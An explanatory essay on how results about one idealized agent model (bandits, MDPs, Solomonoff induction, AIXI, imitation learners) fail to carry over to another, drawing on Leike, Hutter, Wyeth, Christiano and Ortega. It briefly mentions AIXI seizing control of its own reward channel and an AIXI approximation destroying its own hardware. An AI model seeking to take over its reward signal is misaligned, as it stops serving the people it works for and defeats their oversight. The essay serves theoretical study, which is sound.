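# When conclusions drawn from one idealized agent model are wrongly carried over to another

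## What does it mean to carry a result from one agent model to another?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Much of its theory concerns hypothetical agents, such as a forecaster with unlimited computing power or a planner that always finds the best plan. A theorist proves something about such an agent and hopes to learn something about the systems that companies build. An agent model is a formal description of a system that predicts or chooses, with stated assumptions about its information, its options and its world.

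People regularly apply conclusions about one agent model to another, often correctly. They make a transfer error when the argument for the conclusion needs an assumption that doesn't hold in the second model. The error can be hard to spot because the argument is sound for the first model and the two models may look nearly alike.

### Why theorists study agents that nobody can build

The usual defence of unrealistic models is that anyone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing is still confused about what the problem is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment theorist, argues this in *Methodology of Unbounded Analysis*, an essay on reasoning about programs that would need impossible amounts of computing power. His example is computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The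 search is finite, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move end the game in a draw, but no physical computer could finish it. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Abram Demski, commenting on johnswentworth's *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020), called Yudkowsky's essay the standard reference on the subject.

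Formal models also make it harder to answer criticism by reinterpreting the model. AIXI, an ideal reward-maximizing planner, has a complete mathematical specification, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Yudkowsky acknowledges that such models have drawbacks. The agents often know their environment perfectly or can simulate all of it. The environment doesn't change while they think, and it interacts with them only through sensors and motors. Results about them may not generalize, and because nobody can run the program, some mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

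### The models

A predictor assigns probabilities to the next item in a sequence it does not choose. A weather service that publishes a chance of rain each evening is a predictor, as long as nobody seeds the clouds in response to the forecast.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. How well a policy performs depends on the decision problem it is used in. In a bandit problem, each choice gives its reward immediately and does not change the options available later. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler chooses among several levers, each with its own odds, and pulling one does not change the odds of any of them.

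In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions also change the state, and so the later options and rewards. "Markov" marks an assumption: given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets the agent the goal of maximizing the expected discounted return,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

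Here R₁ is the reward from the next step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The value of a state is the expected total from that state onward. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning it optimizes only the immediate result of its action.

A partially observed problem still has a state, but the agent does not see it and has to work from its history of actions and observations. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) adopt this setting in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* to assume as little as possible about the environment. In their test grids, the agent senses only which neighbouring tiles are walls, so only the reward itself distinguishes a tile that gives reward from an empty one.

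An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, but this definition gives no method for finding one. A trained policy is the one that a learning algorithm produces. Sutton and Barto explain that computing an optimal policy exactly requires accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computing power and states with the Markov property, and that in practice at least one of these is usually missing. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, too many to compute an optimal policy exactly. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon still played with exceptional skill, though it may well have chosen badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, the ones that never come up in games against experts.

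### Reading the barometer and moving the needle

Prediction and choice can require different probabilities for the same event. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, but the barometer doesn't affect the weather. Suppose pressure is low on 30 days in 100, a storm follows on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others, and the needle always tracks the pressure. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 80%. Updating on an event as evidence about its causes is called conditioning.

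Now suppose someone opens the case and pushes the needle to "low" without regard to the weather. The needle's position is no longer evidence about the pressure, so the chance of a storm is the same as on any day, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. Setting an event from outside like this is called intervening, and it gives no information about the event's causes.

An intervention on the barometer needle comes "from outside" only if it is independent of the air pressure, as it would be if a randomizing device set the needle. A free choice by the experimenter is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that if an experimenter freely decides to check the pressure first and set the needle to match, the needle and the storm stay correlated. Evidential and causal decision theory are rival accounts of rational choice. Evidential theory says an agent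 should judge its own acts by what they are evidence for, while causal theory says it should judge them by what they cause.

### What a result contains

A result about an agent model consists of assumptions, quantifiers and a conclusion. For example, a basic theorem about MDPs is that for every MDP with finitely many states, actions and rewards, there is a policy whose value in every state is at least as high as that of every other policy. Finiteness and the Markov property are assumptions. The quantifiers are "for every" and "there is", and their order matters. Reversing them gives "there is a policy that is optimal in every MDP", which is false. If one lever gives a higher reward in one MDP and the other lever does in a second MDP, no policy is optimal in both. The conclusion compares the values of policies. It doesn't imply that the agent knows the optimal policy or that any training method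 will find it.

Philosophers of science know the problem from mathematical models that scientists carry from one discipline to another. Humphreys (2019) argues in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* that such a transfer is justified when the assumptions used to construct the model also hold in the new field. If those assumptions are explicit, scientists can check them directly instead of relying on resemblance. One of his examples is a model of growing networks in which each new node links to old nodes in proportion to the links they already have. The number of links per node then follows a pattern called a power law. Sidney Redner tested the proportionality assumption on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and found that it held for papers with up to a hundred citations. Others have applied the model to the World Wide Web without conclusive evidence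 that it describes how the Web grows. Finding a power law there would not be enough, because other processes also produce power laws.

If an assumption behind a result fails in the new model, the conclusion may still be true there, but it has no support until someone supplies a transfer proof, a separate argument that it holds in that model.

### A rule that wins in a bandit and loses in an MDP

A simple first example comes from an exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, with two actions that we can call *quick* and *slow*. In the bandit version, *quick* gives a reward of 1, *slow* gives 0, the agent knows this, and nothing ever changes. Choosing the higher immediate reward is optimal because the total is a sum of rewards and each choice affects only its own reward, so maximizing each one maximizes the total.

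Suppose those two payoffs stay the same, but the choice also determines the next state. After quick, the agent passes through a state that pays 0 and returns to the start. After slow, it passes through a state that pays 2 and returns to the start. An agent using the bandit rule still compares 1 with 0 and takes quick, so it collects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Always taking slow would give it 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Over ten steps, quick totals 5 and slow totals 10. With a discount factor γ, always taking quick is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and always taking slow is worth 2γ/(1 − γ²), so slow is better whenever γ is above ½. At γ = 0.9, the values are about 5.26 for quick and 9.47 for slow.

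The step "each choice affects only its own term" no longer holds, although the payoffs and the agent's knowledge of them are unchanged. For γ below ½ the bandit rule still picks the better action, but the bandit argument no longer explains why, so a transfer error can reach a true conclusion by luck. In any MDP where the action doesn't influence the next state, the rule holds because the one-line proof still works. Checking that it does is a very small transfer proof.

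There is also a repair that works in every finite MDP, which is to score each action by its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the agent acts optimally from there on. At γ = 0.9, quick scores 8.67 and slow 9.47. The agent then needs to look only one step ahead, because the score already counts everything that follows.

The assumption of known payoffs matters too, even within the bandit model. Suppose one lever always pays 1 and another pays 0 or 3 with equal probability, averaging 1.5. An agent tries each lever once, then always pulls the one with the higher observed average. Half the time, the better lever pays 0 on its first try and the agent never pulls it again.

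### What a transfer error is not

Some arguments are wrong even in their original setting. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must conceal a human operator. But he also claimed "a mathematical demonstration, a priori" that no machine could play chess, because one chess move does not follow from another by necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. Yudkowsky admires the sophistication of the passage but calls it entirely wrong. Shannon's search deals with Poe's objection by covering every reply that an opponent could make. The bandit rule is different because it is a true theorem about bandits, and its misuse in an MDP is no reason to retract it.

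Using an unrealistic model within its limits is not an error either. Aslanides and colleagues present AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behavior and say they do not intend them as practical algorithms. A theorem about AIXI can hold even though nobody can run AIXI. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the standard view that an idealization does no harm if it distorts only things that are irrelevant to the question. The same model can therefore be safe for one question and misleading for another. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) gives the example of a clay brick, which can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how the block stacks, but not if the question is how it floats.

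Approximation needs more care, because here a failed assumption may be acceptable. Norton defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system in question, and an idealization as a different system, real or fictitious, whose properties roughly match those of the first. For example, a body falling through thin air has, early in its fall, a speed close to v = gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is an approximation when used to describe that body. A second body falling in a vacuum, where the formula is exact, is an idealization of the first. In either case we can calculate the mismatch, because the next term in the series for the true speed is −gkt²/2, where k measures the friction.

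MDPs have an error estimate of their own, the simulation lemma, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states as follows. Take two MDPs with the same states, actions and γ. Let their rewards differ by at most ε_R, and let their next-state probabilities, with the differences added up over all states, differ by at most ε_P. Then the value of any given policy differs between the two by at most

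ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · V_max / (2(1 − γ)),

where V_max is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ.

Suppose that, in the quick and slow example with γ = 0.9, a choice leaves the agent where it was, as in the bandit, except for a 1 in 200 chance of leading on to the next state. Then ε_R is 0, ε_P is 0.01 and V_max is 20, so no policy's value moves by more than 0.9. In the pure bandit, always taking quick is worth 10 and always taking slow is worth 0, so the bandit rule is provably safe in this modified version. In the full MDP, every choice leads on, so ε_P is 2 and the bound is 180. Since no value in the problem can exceed 20, that bound is uninformative. A direct calculation shows that slow becomes the better action once the chance of moving on exceeds 5 in 9. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the sharpest possible version of the estimate and proves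 that the original is the best linear one as the mismatch shrinks towards zero. For a myopic agent, with γ = 0, only the reward error remains in the bound.

Taking something to infinity does not by itself give an error bound. Norton imagines stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction without end. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the limiting shape, an infinite cylinder, has a ratio of 2. An agent with infinite computing power is also a limiting case, and its properties may differ from those that real agents approach as their computing power grows. A transfer proof is needed to establish whether they match.

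### Five differences between models

Five differences between agent models recur in the disputed cases.

1. Who generates the data. A forecaster's mistakes leave tomorrow's weather alone. An agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, and may lead it into situations unlike anything in its past.
2. How many choices the agent makes. A rule that is best for one choice, or for many that do not interact, can lose over a sequence, as the bandit rule does in the MDP.
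3. How the agent evaluates a choice. It may look at reward or at value, and it may treat its own act as evidence about the world or only as a cause.
4. Whether the policy is optimal or trained. The decision problem alone determines which policies are optimal. What training produces depends also on the algorithm and on the experience it had to learn from.
5. What the agent knows. It may have the payoffs and the workings of the environment from the start, or it may have to infer them from observations that leave much open.

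One change of model can alter several of these at once. If a weather service is given control of a dam's floodgates, the river levels it forecasts depend partly on its own decisions, and water it releases today is no longer available to release tomorrow. A high level downstream used to be good evidence of rain in the hills, but now it may mean only that the service opened the gates.

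## Do the guarantees of an ideal predictor hold for an ideal agent?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal forecaster that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent, AIXI, which uses hypotheses of the same kind to choose actions. The forecaster makes a limited number of errors whichever programming language expresses its hypotheses. But the choice of language can determine everything AIXI does, even though AIXI weighs its hypotheses in the same way.

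Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can fall short of optimal behaviour in a certain sense, whatever fixed prior it starts with. He traced the difficulty to the agent being active, whereas the sequence predictor is passive. Hutter's 2005 convergence theorem covered only the actions that AIXI actually takes. As the essay *The Problem with AIXI* recounts, AIXI researchers have described it as an optimal and universal mathematical solution to the problem of general AI, and this reputation made it tempting to expect the predictor's guarantees to hold for the agent too.

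### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction treats the data as the output of an unknown program. Take a universal machine U, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short explanations count for more. To predict the next bit, the predictor compares M(x0) with M(x1). Programs that got any earlier bit wrong have already dropped out of the sum. Some programs print x and then never print anything again, so M(x0) and M(x1) together can come to less than M(x).

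If some program p generates the true sequence, the predictor makes at most |p| errors, however long the sequence runs. A 1,000-bit program, for example, allows at most 1,000 errors. M of the observed data never falls below 2^(−|p|), because p always stays in the sum. Whenever the predictor predicts the wrong bit, the right bit had a probability of at most ½, so M at least halves. M starts at 1 or less, so it can halve at most |p| times. For noisy data, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a similar bound. If a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of the order of √E.

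The length of the shortest program that prints x, called its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), depends on the machine. But any universal machine can run a translator for any other, and so there is a constant c, the same for every string x, with

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This is the invariance theorem. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, the error bound in the example rises from 1,000 to 6,000 and stays there however long the predictor runs. Leike (2016) cautions in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that c can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. In the long run, though, Solomonoff induction succeeds even on a badly chosen machine.

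The argument holds only if the predictor keeps observing the true sequence regardless of what it predicts. Each error then reduces the weight of the hypotheses that caused it.

### How AIXI chooses

For AIXI, a hypothesis is an environment, a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. A percept e consists of an observation and a reward r. AIXI mixes all such environments ν,

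ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

with weights such as w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)). If it has a lifetime of m steps, it picks the action aₜ that achieves the maximum in

max over aₜ Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum assumes the agent will then choose its best action. The double bar separates the percepts, which get probabilities, from the actions, which the agent chooses. Leike and Hutter stress that an environment is therefore not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts.

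Leike and Hutter also prove that no ordinary algorithm is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices, even if it can revise its answer forever. This is partly because it cannot always tell whether two actions are exactly tied. If the agent accepts nearly optimal actions, there is an algorithm that is guaranteed to settle on its choices.

### A button that the agent never presses

The problem arises even with two hypotheses. An agent can do nothing, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or press a button. In the good environment, pressing gives a reward of 1 per step from then on. In the bad one, a single press traps the agent at a reward of 0 forever. The prior gives the bad environment a weight of 0.9. If a steady reward of 1 has value 1, pressing has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and doing nothing has a value of 0.5, so the agent does nothing.

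The agent then receives a reward of 0.5, as it would in either environment, so Bayes' rule leaves the weight of the bad environment at 0.9. The agent therefore faces the same comparison at every later step and makes the same choice. If the environment is the good one, the agent forgoes half of the attainable reward forever, even though it never makes a wrong prediction.

A passive predictor with the same prior watches someone else press the button. It assigns probability 0.9 to a reward of 0. Observing a reward of 1 rules out the bad environment, so the bad prior causes only one prediction error.

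Hutter's convergence theorem shows that as AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value approaches the true value. This is on-policy learning, and the agent in the example achieves it from the start, since it expects 0.5 per step and gets 0.5. The theorem does not cover the value of actions the agent never takes, which the agent needs in order to know whether its policy is any good.

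The permanence of the trap matters too. Suppose a press in the bad environment lost the agent only one step's reward, after which it could go back to doing nothing. With a discount factor γ, a trial press would then be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5γ, which exceeds 0.5 once γ is above 8/9, so a patient agent would test the button. With a permanent trap, the comparison doesn't depend on γ, and patience doesn't help. Hutter proved that in ergodic MDPs, a class of environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes, the value of a Bayesian agent's policy approaches the optimum, provided that the agent plans further and further ahead as time passes.

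### Universal priors that freeze the agent

A prior of 0.9 on a trap is an arbitrary choice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment, also depends on arbitrary choices. One of their constructions is the dogmatic prior.

Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and that pays 0 forever after the first deviation. Then form the new mixture

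ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The mixture of ν and ξ is still universal, because ξ already includes every computable environment. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so ν's weight stays at 1/(1 + ε). After a deviation, only the ξ part can give any reward, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If π's expected reward under ξ is greater than ε, following π is the only optimal action. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps a weight of 99%, and the agent deviates from π only if it expects π to earn 1% of the maximum reward or less.

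Leike and Hutter show the effect of a dogmatic prior on familiar problems. In a bandit, it can keep AIXI on any lever with a nonzero average reward, and in an MDP it can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π then averages a reward of one third, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent built on a near-perfect predictor therefore fails at prediction. It would succeed if it maximized only the next reward, because the possible loss of later rewards would not affect it.

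Leike and Hutter also calculate that the dogmatic machine needs about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, or about 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Seven extra bits raise a passive predictor's error bound by 7, but they can make AIXI lose nearly all the attainable reward forever. The invariance theorem still holds, so description lengths on the two machines differ only by a constant. But inferring similar performance from similar description lengths relies on errors correcting themselves, and an agent that avoids an action never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake about that action.

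Leike and Hutter's other example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and flips the agent's actions wherever the key has a 1. Every key is equally likely, so every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of percepts. All policies therefore tie, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This result is weaker evidence of a difference between agents and predictors, because every program on this machine is longer than m bits, and Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff induction also has no useful guarantee for the first m steps in that case.

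### When every policy is optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The theorem holds for any universal prior, including the dogmatic ones, which suggests that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

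To prove this by contradiction, we assume that some policy does at least as well as an arbitrary policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. We can construct an environment that replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment is computable, since it only has to store one finite history and one action. The other policy does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. Because the environment class is rich enough to contain such environments for every π, no policy can be outperformed in this way.

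The intelligence measure Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 has the same problem. It scores a policy by its value in each computable environment, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the agent and the test use the same universal Turing machine. But AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a suitable dogmatic prior and the test does not. The policy "do nothing" can score arbitrarily close to the maximum when the test uses the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

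Leike and Hutter agree that their own constructions are unnatural, but allowing only natural machines would require a satisfactory definition of "natural", and nobody has found one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists. A definition could instead require a short translator to and from some reference machine, but we would still have to choose the reference machine.

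### Adding exploration

A Bayesian agent that discounts the future starts to exploit its beliefs before it has tested many of them, so its prior's biases persist. One fix is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be optimal. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does this by adding exploration phases to a Bayesian agent. In every computable environment, and for any universal machine, its average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero. Leike proves a related result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the button example, it would draw the good environment one time in ten, so it would soon press the button.

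Whether it should press is less clear. The agent estimates a 90% chance that pressing will land it in the trap. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and exploration can destroy an agent. The optimality criterion doesn't penalize this enough, because it compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. Every policy earns 0 inside the trap, so an agent that has ruined itself counts as optimal. Leike gets a stronger guarantee by assuming that the agent can recover from mistakes in its environment. Thompson sampling's total loss, compared with the best policy from the start, then grows more slowly than time.

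Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI at the University of Waterloo, does not regard the original behaviour as a defect. He argues that any prior encodes some knowledge, because what counts as simple depends on the language, and that an agent reasonably refuses a test it judges too risky. He adds that people can correct AIXI's misconceptions by giving it a suitable record of interactions instead of letting it explore on its own. In the button example, a record of one press followed by a reward of 1 would be enough. The same kind of record would refute the dogmatic environment, which gives zero probability to any reward after a deviation.

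This is a good defence of the agent, given its prior, but it doesn't restore the predictor's guarantee, and Wyeth doesn't claim that it does. The source of the 0.9 also matters, because someone who has read an accident report may have good grounds for leaving the button alone, whereas the dogmatic machine gives the trap its weight without any evidence.

### Letting the model predict the agent's actions

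AIXI's environments take actions as input. A more direct way to build an agent from Solomonoff induction would be to write actions and percepts in one string and apply M to it. The hypotheses would then have to predict the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings, which would change how an action affects the agent's beliefs.

Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and a press gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses with probability 0.1 and a press gives a reward of 0. An agent that predicts the whole string, including its own actions, treats its press as evidence about which hypothesis is true. After a press, the first hypothesis has weight 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the agent calculates an expected reward of 0.9 for pressing. AIXI treats the press as an input and leaves the weights equal, so it calculates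 an expected reward of 0.5. Learned sequence models can make a similar mistake, known as self-delusion, when they treat their own actions as evidence.

AIXI's separation from its environment leads to what is usually called the anvil problem. AIXI's policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment, much as a video-game player stays outside the game, a comparison mentioned in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). None of AIXI's hypotheses describes an environment that is computing AIXI itself. A real computer running a close approximation of AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own hardware or take itself apart for spare parts. Wyeth replies that AIXI can learn that events in the world affect how well its body carries out its chosen actions, and argues that people could teach a modified version to avoid the anvil.

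### AIXI and existential despair

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a different failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011). He argued that an approximate AIXI would work out that it is part of the physical world, come to doubt that its decisions have any effect, and begin to behave erratically. He imagined a program A running on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire carrying A's inputs in and another carrying its outputs out. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe have a short description, and picking out the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits.

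Two models then fit everything A observes. In Model 1, A's outputs set the signal on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In Model 2, physics determines everything, and A's outputs are not used. Model 2 predicts equally well because its simulation of the universe includes the computer that runs A, and so reproduces A's outputs. Christiano estimates that Model 2 is around 10,000 bits shorter, since it doesn't have to specify how A controls the output wire. Each bit saved doubles a model's weight, so Model 2 gets about 2^10,000 times as much weight as Model 1.

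In Model 2 every action has the same value, so it doesn't affect which action A prefers. Christiano worries about the models in between. Model 3 is like Model 2, except that A gets a large reward if it ever outputs one particular string of 19 bits. Model 3 fits the data until A tries the string, and it is still far shorter than Model 1. A would output the string, not get the reward, and move on to a similar model with a different string. Christiano calls Model 3 intentionally silly, but he seriously claims that arbitrary models of this kind would outweigh the sensible one and determine what the agent does.

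Wyeth replied in the comments on Christiano's post that AIXI's complexity penalty treats actions differently from percepts. An environment program receives the actions as input, so it doesn't have to explain where they come from. If AIXI can see what its body does, a program can explain those observations perfectly by copying the actions from its input, which Wyeth considers simpler than any physical account of the computer. Wyeth concludes that the argument applies mainly to cases where something tampers with AIXI's actions, or to a different agent that uses Solomonoff induction on the whole string of actions and percepts.

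In Wyeth's reading, Christiano carried a conclusion about joint sequences over to AIXI, though Christiano's post correctly defines AIXI's programs as taking the agent's outputs as input. They disagree about which program is shorter. One commenter gave the example of a station that echoes A's outputs back to it. "Repeat the last action" is then a tiny program, and Wyeth looks right. Christiano replied that a simulation of the universe already contains A, so the outputs appear without any further assumption. This is more plausible if the program needs all of physics anyway to predict the rest of what A sees. Nobody in the exchange calculated the program lengths for a specific machine.

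Another difficulty is that Christiano's analysis starts by pretending that A performs perfect Solomonoff induction, though it runs on a physical computer. Model 2 requires an environment program that computes A's outputs, but no program could do this for perfect AIXI, which is incomputable. Commenters objected that even a computable approximation couldn't simulate itself. Christiano replied that humans can't simulate themselves either, yet still come to believe that physical law produces human behaviour. The argument is therefore best read as a conjecture about approximations that reason well about themselves. Christiano recognized that an approximation might escape the problem by failing to notice that the two models agree, but thought relying on this would be fragile.

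Wyeth also expects the "nothing I do matters" hypotheses to cancel out of the agent's calculations. This is true of Model 2, as Christiano also says. Model 3 would cancel only if, for each special string, a model that punishes the string balanced the one that rewards it. Christiano thought it extremely unlikely that all such models would cancel. The results on bad priors support this doubt, because on some universal machines the rewarding model has a shorter program than the punishing one.

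### Does joint AIXI really fail?

For years, researchers generally assumed without proof that an agent built on the whole string would fail. Wyeth and Hutter define such an agent, joint AIXI, and test the assumption. At each step, joint AIXI predicts the next percept from the universal distribution over the entire history, including its own latest action, and uses these predictions to plan for maximum reward. They describe this approach as a kind of sequential evidential decision theory.

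They start with about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same bit as its reward. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never becomes reliably confident that the percept will copy the action. The probability it assigns to the whole run of percepts falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture avoids this because it includes the "copy the action" environment, so the probability it assigns to the run can't fall below that environment's weight.

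The repair is to normalize M. Because some programs stop printing, M's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, and normalization divides each of them by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized model learns to predict the copied bits, and more generally the percepts of any deterministic environment that keeps running, whatever the actions are. So in the copying environment, the probability missing from the right bit had gone to the possibility that the string would end, not to the wrong bit. For instance, if M gave 0.6 to the right bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and the rest to no further output, normalization would raise the right bit's probability to 0.998. Whether a similar result holds for environments with randomness is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

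The negative result is limited because it assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. The adversary's sequence must be incomputable. If a program could generate it, a slightly longer program could generate the whole string in the copying environment, and Solomonoff's error bound would apply again. Wyeth and Hutter allow for the worst case because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about its actions. But a running agent would choose its own actions and might never produce a bad sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

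An earlier construction avoids the question by enlarging the set of hypotheses. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor gave the hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. The agent's own policy is then among the things it can predict, so its actions no longer need to be treated as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to agents that are part of their environment, but think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would apply to an agent that improves itself.

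## Does a good predictor of an expert make a good decision-maker?

One way to build a decision-maker is to record an expert at work, train a model to predict the expert's next action, and then carry out whatever the model predicts. Language models are first trained this way, with human writers as the experts, and so are many systems for driving and robotics. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down a reward. But it relies on the assumption that a good predictor of the expert will also act well in the expert's place, which can be false even when every prediction is correct.

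### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give a minimal example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Recordings of the expert show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. A model trained on them learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both facts are true, and anyone who sees the expert reach for box 1 should be certain it holds the prize.

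Now suppose the model makes the choice itself. It samples a box from its prediction of the expert and gets box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The model predicts success with probability 1, and would have been just as certain if it had chosen box 2. Yet it had no information about the prize, so its choice is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this mistaken certainty a self-delusion. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, it leaves out the factor for how likely the expert was to open that box. Its probabilities for the prize's location then stay at 50–50, and it correctly predicts success with probability ½.

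More recordings would not help, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly. We can infer where the prize is from a choice only if the chooser knows where it is, and that is no longer true once the model makes the choices.

Conditioning and intervening agree if the model sees where the prize is before it chooses, because the choice then adds no information. They also agree if no hidden variable influences both the choice and the outcome. In many real tasks the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, so the two differ little. Conditioning would also be correct if the choice determined the location, for example if an assistant put the prize in whichever box the player picked. The recordings would look the same in that case, so determining which calculation is correct requires knowing the causal structure.

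With repeated choices, the delusion can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues modelled a slightly unreliable expert playing a bandit with five arms. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitates this expert without knowing the best arm, pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, the pull counts 6 to 1 in favour of arm 3 and the missing reward only 3 to 1 against. Its probability that arm 3 is best therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/3 despite the failure. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 1/13.

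Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong arm, while all three intervening runs ended up mostly pulling the best one. The intervening policy is Thompson sampling, the exploration method that also gets AIXI to press its button.

To train a model to act this way, Ortega and colleagues let it choose its own actions and then have the expert say what the right action would have been. The model's training error depends on the expert's answer, so its own choices never count as evidence. This requires an expert during training, and Ortega and colleagues regard learning such a policy from recordings alone as an open problem. If the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from a game with the prize somewhere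 else.

### How copying errors grow

A different problem arises when the imitator sees everything the expert sees but copies imperfectly. The standard method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the model errs with probability e at each step as long as it stays on the expert's path. After an error it may be somewhere the expert never went, with no recordings to guide it, and in the worst case it earns nothing from then on. An error at step t of T then costs about T − t steps of reward, and adding this up over all steps gives an expected loss of about

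e × T² / 2.

With e = 0.001 and one point available per step, the imitator loses about 5 points over 100 steps and about 19 over 200. A forecaster with the same error rate, who sees the true outcome after each prediction, would average 0.1 errors over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

Ross and Bagnell published the classic bound of this form in 2010 and showed that problems with only three states can attain it. One remedy is the DAgger algorithm, in which the imitator acts and the expert says what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. With DAgger, the loss grows in proportion to T if single mistakes are easy to recover from. Many researchers drew the general lesson that, over long tasks, learning from recordings is fundamentally worse than learning from an expert who can be consulted.

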